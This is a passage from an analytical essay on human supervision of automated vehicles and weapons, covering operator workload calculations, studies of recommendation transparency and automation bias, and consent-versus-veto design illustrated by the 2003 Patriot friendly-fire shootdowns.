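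A designer can include schedule reviews by giving the operator a budget of time. Suppose that a proper review takes 15 seconds, that the operator should be busy at most 70% of the time, and that each vehicle takes up 30 seconds in every 330, as before:

| Prompt every | Time spent on schedules | Time left for vehicles | Vehicles that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 45 seconds | 33% | 37% | 4 |
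| 120 seconds | 12.5% | 57.5% | 6 |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that the number of vehicles one person can supervise means little without the rate of decisions. In this example, prompting the operator every 120 seconds instead of every 30 allows four more vehicles, without any improvement in the vehicles or the operator. But the vehicles may then follow an outdated schedule for up to two minutes, so the designer has to know how quickly schedules become outdated.

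### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape*, the 2026 paper on supervising drone fleets, allows a rare comparison between a fan-out estimate and what people did. The pilot wears a mixed-reality headset that shows a miniature city on a virtual table, with small drones moving around the buildings they are inspecting. The drones plan their own routes. The pilot relaunches them after charging, sends them to other walls, and flies one by hand if it loses its GPS signal or comes close to a collision.

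The researchers timed these jobs in trial runs. Relaunching a drone took about five seconds, manual control about 38, and planning a new route about 51. The average, weighted by how often each job came up, was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, so the estimate was that one person could supervise 263/24.8, or 10.6, drones. This calculation doesn't add 1 because the 263 seconds are measured from one interaction to the next.

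Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in seven-minute missions. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display, and asked about the state of the inspection and the drones, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the inspection's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
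| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness came between five and ten drones, fewer than the formula allows. Some of the loss may reflect harder questions, since a bigger fleet had more stopped drones to track. But productivity per drone hardly changed over the same range, so someone who looked only at the number of points covered would have concluded that ten drones were as easy to supervise as five.

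*FleetScape* treats the drop in productivity at 15 drones as a sign of strain. That may be too harsh, because the site had only 532 inspection points. At the ten-drone fleet's rate per drone, 15 drones would have covered about 573, so they were probably running out of points to inspect.

The estimate also explains how the pilots' behavior changed. On the same timings, five drones would keep a pilot busy for 47% of the mission and ten for 94%. Fifteen would need 141%, more time than the mission allowed, so the pilots mostly stopped improving the routes, left the drones to the autopilot, and stepped in when an alert sounded. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and he would do fifteen only in a simulator.

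These figures are rough because they come from six pilots on short simulator missions. *FleetScape* calls 10.6 vehicles an upper bound, since radio delays and poor camera feeds in real operations would lengthen each interaction, and it treats five to ten as the practical range. Applying the 70% limit to the 10.6 estimate gives about seven vehicles.

### Controlling vehicles and being available to answer them

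The pilots with 15 drones had a somewhat different job from the pilots with five. A drone that lost its GPS signal stopped and requested help, and the pilot's main contribution was to respond. One person can respond to requests from far more vehicles than they can supervise. If each vehicle requests help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes to handle, the fan-out formula gives 7,200 seconds/120 seconds + 1, or 61 vehicles.

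But the person answering those calls doesn't know what the other 60 vehicles are doing. They hear about a problem only if the vehicle detects it, so they can't catch the error when a vehicle misreads the situation and carries on. They also have to understand each new situation from scratch, which takes time and can lead to wrong answers.

Calls are also much less independent than the formula assumes. If a network failure stops ten vehicles at once, the last one waits 18 minutes before anyone looks at it. This may be tolerable for a delivery drone that can land safely by itself, but not for a car blocking a junction. Staffing therefore has to account for the worst plausible cluster of calls as well as the average.

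A ratio published by a delivery-drone company, a driverless-car company or a regulator could describe a person who watches the vehicles or one who waits for them to call, and it could count only vehicles in motion or every vehicle the company owns. Interpreting the ratio also requires knowing how long a vehicle may have to wait and what it does in the meantime. A rule that sets only a maximum number of vehicles per person specifies none of this, and an operator could comply with it while approving every request without reading it.

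The commander of a very large swarm can give orders to groups of drones. Two pilots in the *FleetScape* study suggested grouping drones, for example by building, and supervising the groups instead of each drone. In OPS-USERS, the operator already assigns tasks to the whole team. In such systems, the number of aircraft can grow without adding many decisions, at least while everything works. But *FleetScape* warns that drones are hard to manage purely as groups, because each has its own state. If one drone in a group of 20 has a failing battery and another is about to hit a wall, the commander has to deal with individual vehicles, and the formula applies again with all 20 counted.

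## Showing a recommendation so that it can be checked

An operator with 11 vehicles may have only about 20 seconds for each decision, so recommendations have to be quick to check. If the screen shows only the recommendation, the operator has to redo the planner's work from raw data to check it. If the screen also shows the reasons for the recommendation, the operator may spot a mistake in a few seconds, but the reasons may also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

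### Ranking the options or only filtering them

Filtering removes options that can't work, such as a vehicle without enough fuel. Ranking orders the workable options by weighing one advantage against another. An operator can usually check a filter against a single fact, but has to make the whole judgment again to check a ranking.

The Tomahawk retargeting prototype allowed a direct comparison between versions with and without ranking. In Cummings's 2004 account of the project, the controller had 8 to 16 missiles in flight. Cummings and Guerlain describe the prototype as a printed grid with a row for each missile and a column for each target. A number in a cell gave the time left to send that missile to that target, and a blank cell meant that the missile couldn't go there. The ranked version added a circle beside each candidate, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. An algorithm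 calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling.

The students decided much faster with the circles (a partial eta squared of 0.37, where 0.14 usually counts as large), but no more accurately. Students shown a wrong top choice made more errors than students shown a right one, but decided about as quickly. If they had noticed that the circles conflicted with their intelligence briefing, some of them would probably have slowed down to work out which to believe.

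Cummings and Guerlain's trials are thin evidence for a rule about weapons. Their paper charts the right and wrong answers from the trials with circles, but it gives no average times and no error counts for the trials without circles. A designer therefore can't tell how many seconds the ranking saved or how many extra mistakes it caused. Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of the next prototype.

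A filter can also wrongly hide the best option. The grid reduced this risk by keeping a row for every missile, so the controller could see when the software had excluded one. A short reason in the blank cell, such as "not enough fuel," would also let the controller check whether the exclusion was correct.

Studies of route planners for airline pilots suggest that some people never compare the options. Cummings's 2004 paper reports that 40% of pilots reasoned little or not at all before deferring to a planner's wrong routes. Showing better reasons on the screen won't help a pilot who doesn't read them, but asking the pilot to choose a route before showing the advice might.

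### Showing the situation or commanding an action

A command display shows the operator what to do, while a status display shows what is happening and lets the operator decide how to respond. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. As Cummings and Guerlain summarize it, pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots without an aid, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No planner is perfectly reliable, so taken literally, their advice would rule out recommendations altogether.

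Status displays also suit the way experienced officers seem to decide. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an analysis of 14 real incidents involving command teams on U.S. Navy cruisers. The officers reached about 87% of their judgments about the situation by recognizing a familiar pattern, and compared several courses of action in only 5% of cases. Once they thought they knew what was happening, they usually knew what to do. A clear picture of the situation would therefore be more useful than a ranked list of responses, which would arrive after the important judgment.

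But a display can show the situation and still leave out a fact that operators need. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending toward them, but it was climbing. Cummings points out that the display didn't show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings from different times in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

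Hutchins and colleagues explain that officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, so whether they are climbing or descending is an important clue. To find out, an operator had to remember, for example, that an aircraft had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract the current reading, while following several other aircraft. The team on the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds for the whole decision.

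Hutchins and colleagues proposed a graph of each aircraft's altitude, speed, course and range over time, with the reach of both sides' weapons drawn on it. An operator could then see a climb instead of calculating it. The graph spares the operator the arithmetic needed to decide whether to fire, but it does not recommend a decision.

The missing graph probably doesn't explain the whole error. Five people at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending. If they had only made subtraction mistakes, we might expect some to have reported a climb. One report may have influenced the others, and the Navy's investigation suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data played a major part. A graph wouldn't have removed the stress, but it would have given a crew member who looked at it a simple way to contradict the others.

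### Showing the planner's reasoning

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how fully an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and how uncertain its conclusions are. Many studies of unmanned vehicles use a three-level model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. Level 1 shows the software's goals and proposed action, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

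Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. The software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the software was wrong on three of every eight. More transparency made their use of the advice more accurate without slowing them down or raising their workload. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes two similar studies in which transparency led participants to accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often.

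Later work at the University of Western Australia found a less encouraging result for correct rejections. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover it. The weights of these factors differed between missions, and rain or other conditions along a route could change their values.

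A decision aid called the Recommender chose a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, it showed how much weight it gave each quality. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle it rated better on each quality and bar graphs of how it had calculated the values. If it had accounted for a condition such as rain, a symbol appeared above the bar with the amount added or subtracted. If it had left out the rain, the symbol was missing, and a student could discover the omission by looking at the map.

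The table shows the results for the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence. The last two rows convert the rates into numbers of missions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Right plans refused, per 100 missions | 11 | 7 |
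| Wrong plans approved, per 100 missions | 7 | 7 |

Transparency made the students more accurate and slightly faster, but almost all of the gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct plans. They approved as many wrong plans as before. This is still a real improvement for routine searches, but if a wrong approval could destroy a friendly vehicle, rejecting a correct plan is the less important mistake.

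The students had practiced 20 missions without the Recommender and chosen correctly 84% of the time. With it, their overall accuracy works out to about 82% with low transparency and 87% with high transparency. By these figures, higher transparency lowers the break-even reliability from about 92% to about 61%, though small changes in the averages would change both numbers a lot. When the advice was wrong, students did worse than in practice at both transparency levels, similar to the result with the icing aid. The comparison is rough because students probably improved after practice and the missions with wrong advice may have been harder.

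The setting also made checking easier than it would be in the field. The students saw everything they needed on one screen, had no other task, and learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was wrong so often that they had good reason to check it. An operator whose planner fails once a week gets much less practice at catching failures.

### Whether reasons make wrong advice more persuasive

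With explanations, the students accepted more right plans and about the same number of wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the advice more persuasive, the students would have accepted more of both, so they had become better at telling right plans from wrong ones, though also more inclined to agree.

Researchers separate these effects with two measures. One is sensitivity, or how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and the other is bias, or how strongly they lean toward agreeing. If *A* is the rate of accepting right advice, *W* is the rate of accepting wrong advice, and *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, then

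sensitivity = *z*(*A*) − *z*(*W*)

bias = −[*z*(*A*) + *z*(*W*)] / 2.

A negative bias means a tendency to agree. With high transparency, the 64 students' average sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18, while their average bias went from −0.23 to −0.40. Using the average rates in the table, I estimate that students with the new sensitivity and the old bias would have rejected about 77% of the wrong plans instead of 73%. The worry therefore has some basis, because the stronger tendency to agree cancelled most of the improvement in catching mistakes that higher sensitivity could have produced.

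Greater transparency had worse results in a study by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues. It increased the tendency to agree, reduced correct rejections, and made people less able to tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was relatively unreliable. It did not help when the aid was highly reliable, possibly because people looked at the explanations less closely. This is a problem for designers, because people are least likely to check a good planner.

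*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) claims more directly that explanations make automation bias worse. In the study, 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience watched 90-second videos of missions with four small search drones. When a drone changed its behavior, the interface explained why, for example that it was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist, or following someone because it had detected a person.

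In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person. The workers answered 23% of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experts also accepted the false detection. But every video included explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without them. The two videos also showed different events, and several workers had trouble recognizing objects in the footage. The result shows only that explanations didn't prevent people from accepting a false claim, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude more than that.

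Their comparison of short and detailed explanations is more useful. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of workers understood both events with short explanations and 48% did with detailed ones. Workload was about the same, with median scores of 86 and 84.5 out of 100. The groups were small, but the result fits complaints from workers and experts that too much happened too fast. More than 80% of workers looked at the drone's video to check a single event, or wanted to, but only about 20% looked at both videos when there were two events.

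These studies use "explanation" for different things. Telling the operator that the drone is following someone because it detected a person mostly repeats the claim. The missing rain symbol in the Recommender's graph gives the operator something to compare with the map. Reasons probably help most when the operator can check each one against separate evidence without opening another window.

Even when a recommendation can be checked, people may need a reason to check it. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with vehicle missions, students received messages telling them to slow down and check carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate. The messages did not improve their accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues compared letting people choose how much of the reasoning to see with showing them a fixed level. Giving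 people the choice doesn't seem to help either.

### Leaving the recommendation out

A designer could keep the bar graphs and remove the advice, so that the operator would have to use the information to reach a decision rather than to judge a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students on a similar task, now with a 60-second limit. One group saw no extra information, a second saw bars with the final value for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the software had calculated those values. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

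The recommendation was right on 82.5% of missions. Students chose correctly 89% of the time with it and 85% without it, so together they did better than either the software or the students alone. They were also about a second faster with it. Students who saw the extra information chose correctly 91% of the time with the recommendation and 86% without it.

This is hard to reconcile with a general rule in favor of status displays. The recommendation was far from perfect but helped on average. However, an average can hide serious losses on the missions where the advice was wrong, and those missions matter most for weapon release.

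Gegoff and colleagues also asked the students who saw extra information whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant, which fits the idea that people examine information more closely when they have to decide for themselves, but it amounts to only one mission in a hundred. The high accuracy in both cases may be more interesting. Students in the 2024 experiment, who didn't have to answer this question, rejected only 73% of the wrong advice. Having to answer may have made students check the information, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

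The extra information improved accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it. That doesn't quite show that information and recommendations need each other, because the test for a difference between the two effects found nothing significant. The results for speed are clearer:

| | Final values only | Values and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
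| Workload (0 to 100) | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.14 | 2.57 |

Students were faster when the display showed the calculation than when it showed only the final value, because they could look for a missing symbol or a wrong number instead of repeating the calculation. Students who saw no extra information were faster still, at 14.2 seconds, so the display did add some reading. The detailed drone explanations, by contrast, included operational details that people didn't need for the decision. A display with a lot of information can still be quick to check if the extra material saves the operator some work.

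### Showing how sure the planner is

Operators who can't check every recommendation could focus on those to which the planner assigns the lowest confidence. In a 2006 study, McGuirl and Sarter gave some pilots a graph of an icing aid's current and past confidence. These pilots showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But as Tatasciore and colleagues note, many of them adopted a policy of rejecting all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

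The 2024 Recommender experiment tested a simpler display. For 67 of the students, it labeled the Recommender either "highly confident," meaning right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident," meaning right 60% of the time. The students knew these percentages, and each label appeared on half of the missions.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 87% | 91% |
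| Correct rejections | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels led students to check plans somewhat more carefully where errors were common and somewhat less carefully where errors were rare, but students with labels were no more accurate overall than students without them. Per 100 missions, students with labels approved about five wrong plans marked "somewhat confident" and two marked "highly confident," about the same total as students without labels. High transparency didn't make the labels more useful.

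People would probably approve more wrong plans from a brittle planner, because its confidence labels could be less accurate than those in the experiment. A planner calculates its confidence from the data it has, so it can assign high confidence to a plan to track a hostile boat when a chat message has just identified the boat as friendly. If all 25 wrong plans had carried the "highly confident" label and students had rejected 64% of them, they would have approved nine instead of seven.

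*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) likewise found that showing a valid confidence measure on each trial didn't help, though instructions about simple features of the algorithm did. For a vehicle planner, that suggests telling operators in training what the planner leaves out, such as information that arrives by chat, and reminding them on screen of the relevant omission.

There are still reasons to show uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that trust stopped rising once the interface showed uncertainty. A designer who chose the display operators liked best might well remove this useful information. It is probably better to name the source of the uncertainty, such as an old position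 report, because the operator can do something about that.

### A recommendation panel

Suppose that OPS-USERS, the simulator with two helicopters and a boat, proposes a change at 14:05. It wants to send a helicopter to look again at contact 14, a vessel labeled "unknown." A good panel might contain the following:

| Part of the panel | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Helicopter 2 goes to contact 14 and arrives at 14:09. |
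| What the change costs | The north bay search stops now and resumes at 14:16. |
| Other vehicles | The boat could arrive at 14:17 without stopping any search. Helicopter 1 doesn't have enough fuel. |
| Calculation | Helicopter 2: 3 minutes' flight + 1 minute for headwind. Boat: 12 minutes, no delays. |
| Information used | Contact 14's position is from 13:58. Its label is from 13:51. |
| Information not used | Chat message, 14:02: "Contact 14 is our supply boat." |

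The map beside the panel shows the two routes, the wind and the last known position, so the operator can check the calculation without opening another window. The panel doesn't give the plan a score or a confidence percentage, and it doesn't use the larger size or yellow outline that the display in the 2025 experiment used to mark the proposed vehicle. The operator can see why Helicopter 1 is unavailable and can compare an eight-minute delay with an interrupted search.

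In this case, the operator can catch the mistake by reading the last row. The calculation is correct, and the planner would be right to investigate the vessel if it were unknown. But the operator can see that the message is newer than the label, change the label to "friendly," and let the helicopter carry on searching. The software can find such messages by searching recent ones for the contact's number, without having to understand them. Since some messages will describe the vessel without using its number, the panel should also keep the latest few messages visible.

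These studies support parts of the panel, but none tested those parts together. The students needed about 11 seconds to compare two vehicles on three qualities, and they had nothing else to do. An operator returning from another vehicle would probably need longer, so a designer should measure how long people take to catch planted errors before deciding how many vehicles one operator can supervise with the panel. If reading the panel takes too long, it could show the calculation only for values that have changed since the last proposal.

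For weapon release, the panel would show a graph of the target's recent movements, the latest image, the source and time of the "hostile" label, and any message that contradicts that label. If the target is an aircraft, its altitude would appear as a line that rises or falls. The panel would omit the proposed change and give no advice on whether to attack.

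## Designing the approval and the veto

A clear recommendation panel doesn't help the operator if the software acts before the operator has read it. Under management by consent, the software waits for approval before acting. Management by exception instead starts a countdown, and the software acts when it ends unless the operator vetoes the action. Both can use the same screen, and an attentive operator with plenty of time would get much the same results from either. The results differ when the operator is busy, absent or mistaken about what a command does.

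### When the operator does nothing

Suppose OPS-USERS proposes to take a helicopter off its search while the operator is identifying a target in another window.

| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reads the proposal and agrees | The operator clicks and the helicopter moves | The operator does nothing and the helicopter moves |
| The operator never sees the proposal | The search continues | The helicopter moves |
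| The operator responds without reading | A wrong move may go ahead | A right move may stop |
| The radio link to the operator fails | The search continues | The helicopter moves, unless the designer has ruled that out |
| The log afterward | A click, with or without a reading behind it | No click, from someone who agreed or someone who was looking elsewhere |

A designer can compare consent and exception by estimating what happens when a distracted operator misses proposals. Suppose the planner makes 100 proposals, 90 of them right, and the operator misses one in five. About 18 of the 20 missed proposals will be right and two will be wrong. Under consent, the team loses the 18 useful actions or gets them late, while under exception the two wrong actions go ahead. Exception is therefore the better default only if a wrong action is less than nine times as bad as a lost useful one. If the planner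 is right a share *r* of the time, the break-even ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*).

For a search route, a wrong move and a missed one cost about the same, so exception makes sense. For a missile aimed at a boat that might be friendly, consent does. (The calculation assumes that the planner is as reliable when the operator is distracted as at other times. That may be optimistic, since strange situations tend to produce bad proposals and busy operators together.)

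Air defense is harder, because doing nothing about an incoming missile can also kill people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the U.S. Army's Patriot system works by consent in semi-automatic mode and by exception in automatic mode. An engineer told Hawley, an Army psychologist, that the contractor had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little is friendly. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers, and when the Army first fielded it, the guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

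During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Hawley argues that the Army's apparent success made it complacent. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the problem, but it had no effect.

Neither setting helps when the software proposes nothing. During the same war, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud, and its crew had no proposal to approve or veto. The cause was a tracking error that grew the longer the system ran, according to a government report quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database.

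### The Tornado

The two Patriot shootdowns happened in the spring of 2003, though Cummings dates them to 2004. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry into the first shootdown, which happened on 22 March.

A Tornado jet had just begun descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

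Several things had gone wrong before the crew made any decision:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying without IFF, but the crew would have had to know that theirs had failed.
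- The coalition's aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, which the battery hadn't loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

The inquiry also blames training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at recognizing false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

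*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as its example of an organization that taught its people to over-rely on software. The training supports that claim. But it's not obvious that this crew had any contrary information to overlook, because the battery checked the aircraft's identity and the result agreed with the software.

This check wasn't independent, because the software had already used the lack of an IFF reply to classify the Tornado as a missile. A crew that took the silence as confirmation was counting the same missing signal twice. The display gave the crew the conclusion as a symbol. It could have made the double counting plain by also listing what the classification was based on ("descending toward battery; no IFF reply") and what was missing ("unencrypted codes not loaded").

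The lack of an IFF reply was also weak evidence that an object was a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, against nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If IFF failed on one friendly flight in ten (an illustrative figure), about 4,100 friendly flights would have sent no reply, or more than 450 for every missile. Although a reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, an object that sent none would still be far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. Nearly all the evidence for firing therefore had to come from the flight path, and the criteria for judging it were too broad.

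The same numbers show how operators can come to trust a system that often gives bad advice. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft. The system was therefore wrong 18% of the time when it was about to fire, which is the rate that matters for designing an approval step. Its performance still looked excellent overall, because it fired on only about one coalition flight in 20,000.

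### Ten seconds or a minute

Cummings reports that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds for the decision about the Tornado, but the British inquiry says the Patriot crew had about a minute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives less than ten seconds from detecting the target to hitting it, which contradicts the inquiry's figure.

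The inquiry's figure probably deserves the most weight. Its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions ten seconds in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The figures may also be measured from different moments.

The lesson depends on whether the crew had ten seconds or a minute. They could hardly have checked anything in ten seconds, so the remedy would be more time. With a minute, they had time for a check but no good source to check against, and they had been trained not to wait. More time would then have helped mainly because they could have watched the aircraft long enough to see that it wasn't a missile.

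Cummings's claim that both shootdowns happened under management by exception is also doubtful. The inquiry describes a crew that decided to engage and launched, and Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. The Tornado shootdown therefore looks like a failure of management by consent.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (July 2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended manual operation and warned against "autonomous fire units." The British inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean a battery cut off from headquarters, not software that fires by itself. Switching such a battery to manual operation would give its crew more authority but no more information.

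### The F/A-18 and the "second look"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still start an engagement, but nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a target with its own radar and hit a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

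Official accounts differ from Hawley's, in which nobody decided to fire. A 2004 Washington Post report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says that an investigation for U.S. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the command's summary as saying that the center's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". On that account, the center meant to fire, and the second look worked as designed but relied on bad information.

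The agreement of three crews was less reassuring than it sounds, because they may all have been relying on the same false track. If so, the extra crews' approvals added no evidence.

If Hawley is right, the fault in the second look was that a single command, "Ready," both prepared the launcher and removed the only thing stopping it from firing. Whether it did both depended on a setting at the batteries, and the person giving the order was somewhere else. A safer design would keep preparing and firing as separate commands in every mode, attach the approval to a particular target, and label the control with what will happen next, such as "Fire two interceptors at track 31 now."

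The officer in Hawley's account was wrong about what his own order would do, which is a different failure from automation bias. More skepticism about the radar track might not have corrected his mistake. But an Army board found enough evidence to have stopped the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias.

He sees a deeper problem in the automatic mode, which was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. An operator who disagreed with one classification could accept the software's whole process or stop it. For a team of unmanned vehicles, intermediate controls might include holding one target for another look, ruling out attacks in one area, or correcting a label while everything else continues.

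The Army has since added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training time hadn't grown much and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events didn't go as planned.

Giving people more of the work doesn't remove the risk either. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's similar Aegis system, whose crews learn to distrust the equipment and do much of the identification themselves. By their account, the Aegis system aboard the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew misidentified it. A 1991 Navy training manual also contains the familiar rule that crews should assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply doesn't come.

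### Budgeting a veto window

A veto is useful only if the operator can finish the necessary checks before the countdown ends. Suppose the operator needs to look at the latest image, read the recent messages and confirm the target's position, and each check takes four seconds. The three checks take 12 seconds, which is too long for a ten-second countdown even if the operator is already looking at the right part of the screen when it starts.

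In practice the operator also has to notice the alert and press the button. If noticing takes two seconds and pressing takes one, a full review needs 15 seconds. A second alert at the same moment halves the time available for each:

| Window | Alerts at once | Time per alert | Left for checking | Whole checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 0 |
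| 60 seconds | 1 | 60 seconds | 57 seconds | All 3 |
| 60 seconds | 4 | 15 seconds | 12 seconds | All 3 |
| 60 seconds | 5 | 12 seconds | 9 seconds | 2 |

An operator who receives two alerts in ten seconds can still press the veto button twice, so the system meets a requirement for a human veto. But the operator would have to veto both proposals, veto neither, or guess which one to veto.

A veto window that is long enough for the average review can still be too short for many others. If the three checks take 12 seconds on average but 20 seconds one time in 20, a 15-second window will cut off many reviews, probably the difficult ones. The designer needs about 23 seconds to cover 19 reviews in 20. The veto also has to reach the vehicle, so any radio delay reduces the operator's time, and the countdown should end at the last moment when a veto still works.

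Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It is hard to object to this as a minimum, and the group doesn't claim that five seconds is always enough. But by the figures above, it leaves two seconds for checking, which is less than any single check takes. A rule that named the checks and required enough time for most trained operators to complete them would be harder to write but would offer more protection.

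When the checks don't fit in the time available, the designer can sometimes allow more. A helicopter can hover, and an armed aircraft can usually circle. The second countdown can wait until the operator has dealt with the first. Putting the image, the messages and the position on one screen shortens each check. Some checks can also happen before any alert. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would settle part of the identification.

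These measures may not be enough against a volley of ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that such attacks call for a high level of automation, because they could overwhelm operators who insisted on directing each engagement. People then make the useful decisions earlier, by choosing when to switch to automatic, in which part of the sky, and against which kinds of target. A ten-second veto might stop an obvious mistake here, but a designer shouldn't count it as a review.

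### What time pressure does to reliance

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people rely more on software when they are in a hurry. Participants used a simulated strike planner to match Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or by pressing a button for an automatic plan. The automatic plan always met the firm constraints, such as the right warhead for each mission, but usually wasn't the best available.

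Participants had five minutes for each scenario. In the high-pressure one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The analysis covered 16 people, mostly students at MIT. Under pressure, the odds of making more use of the automatic planner doubled, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. Neither their scores nor their sequences of actions changed significantly.

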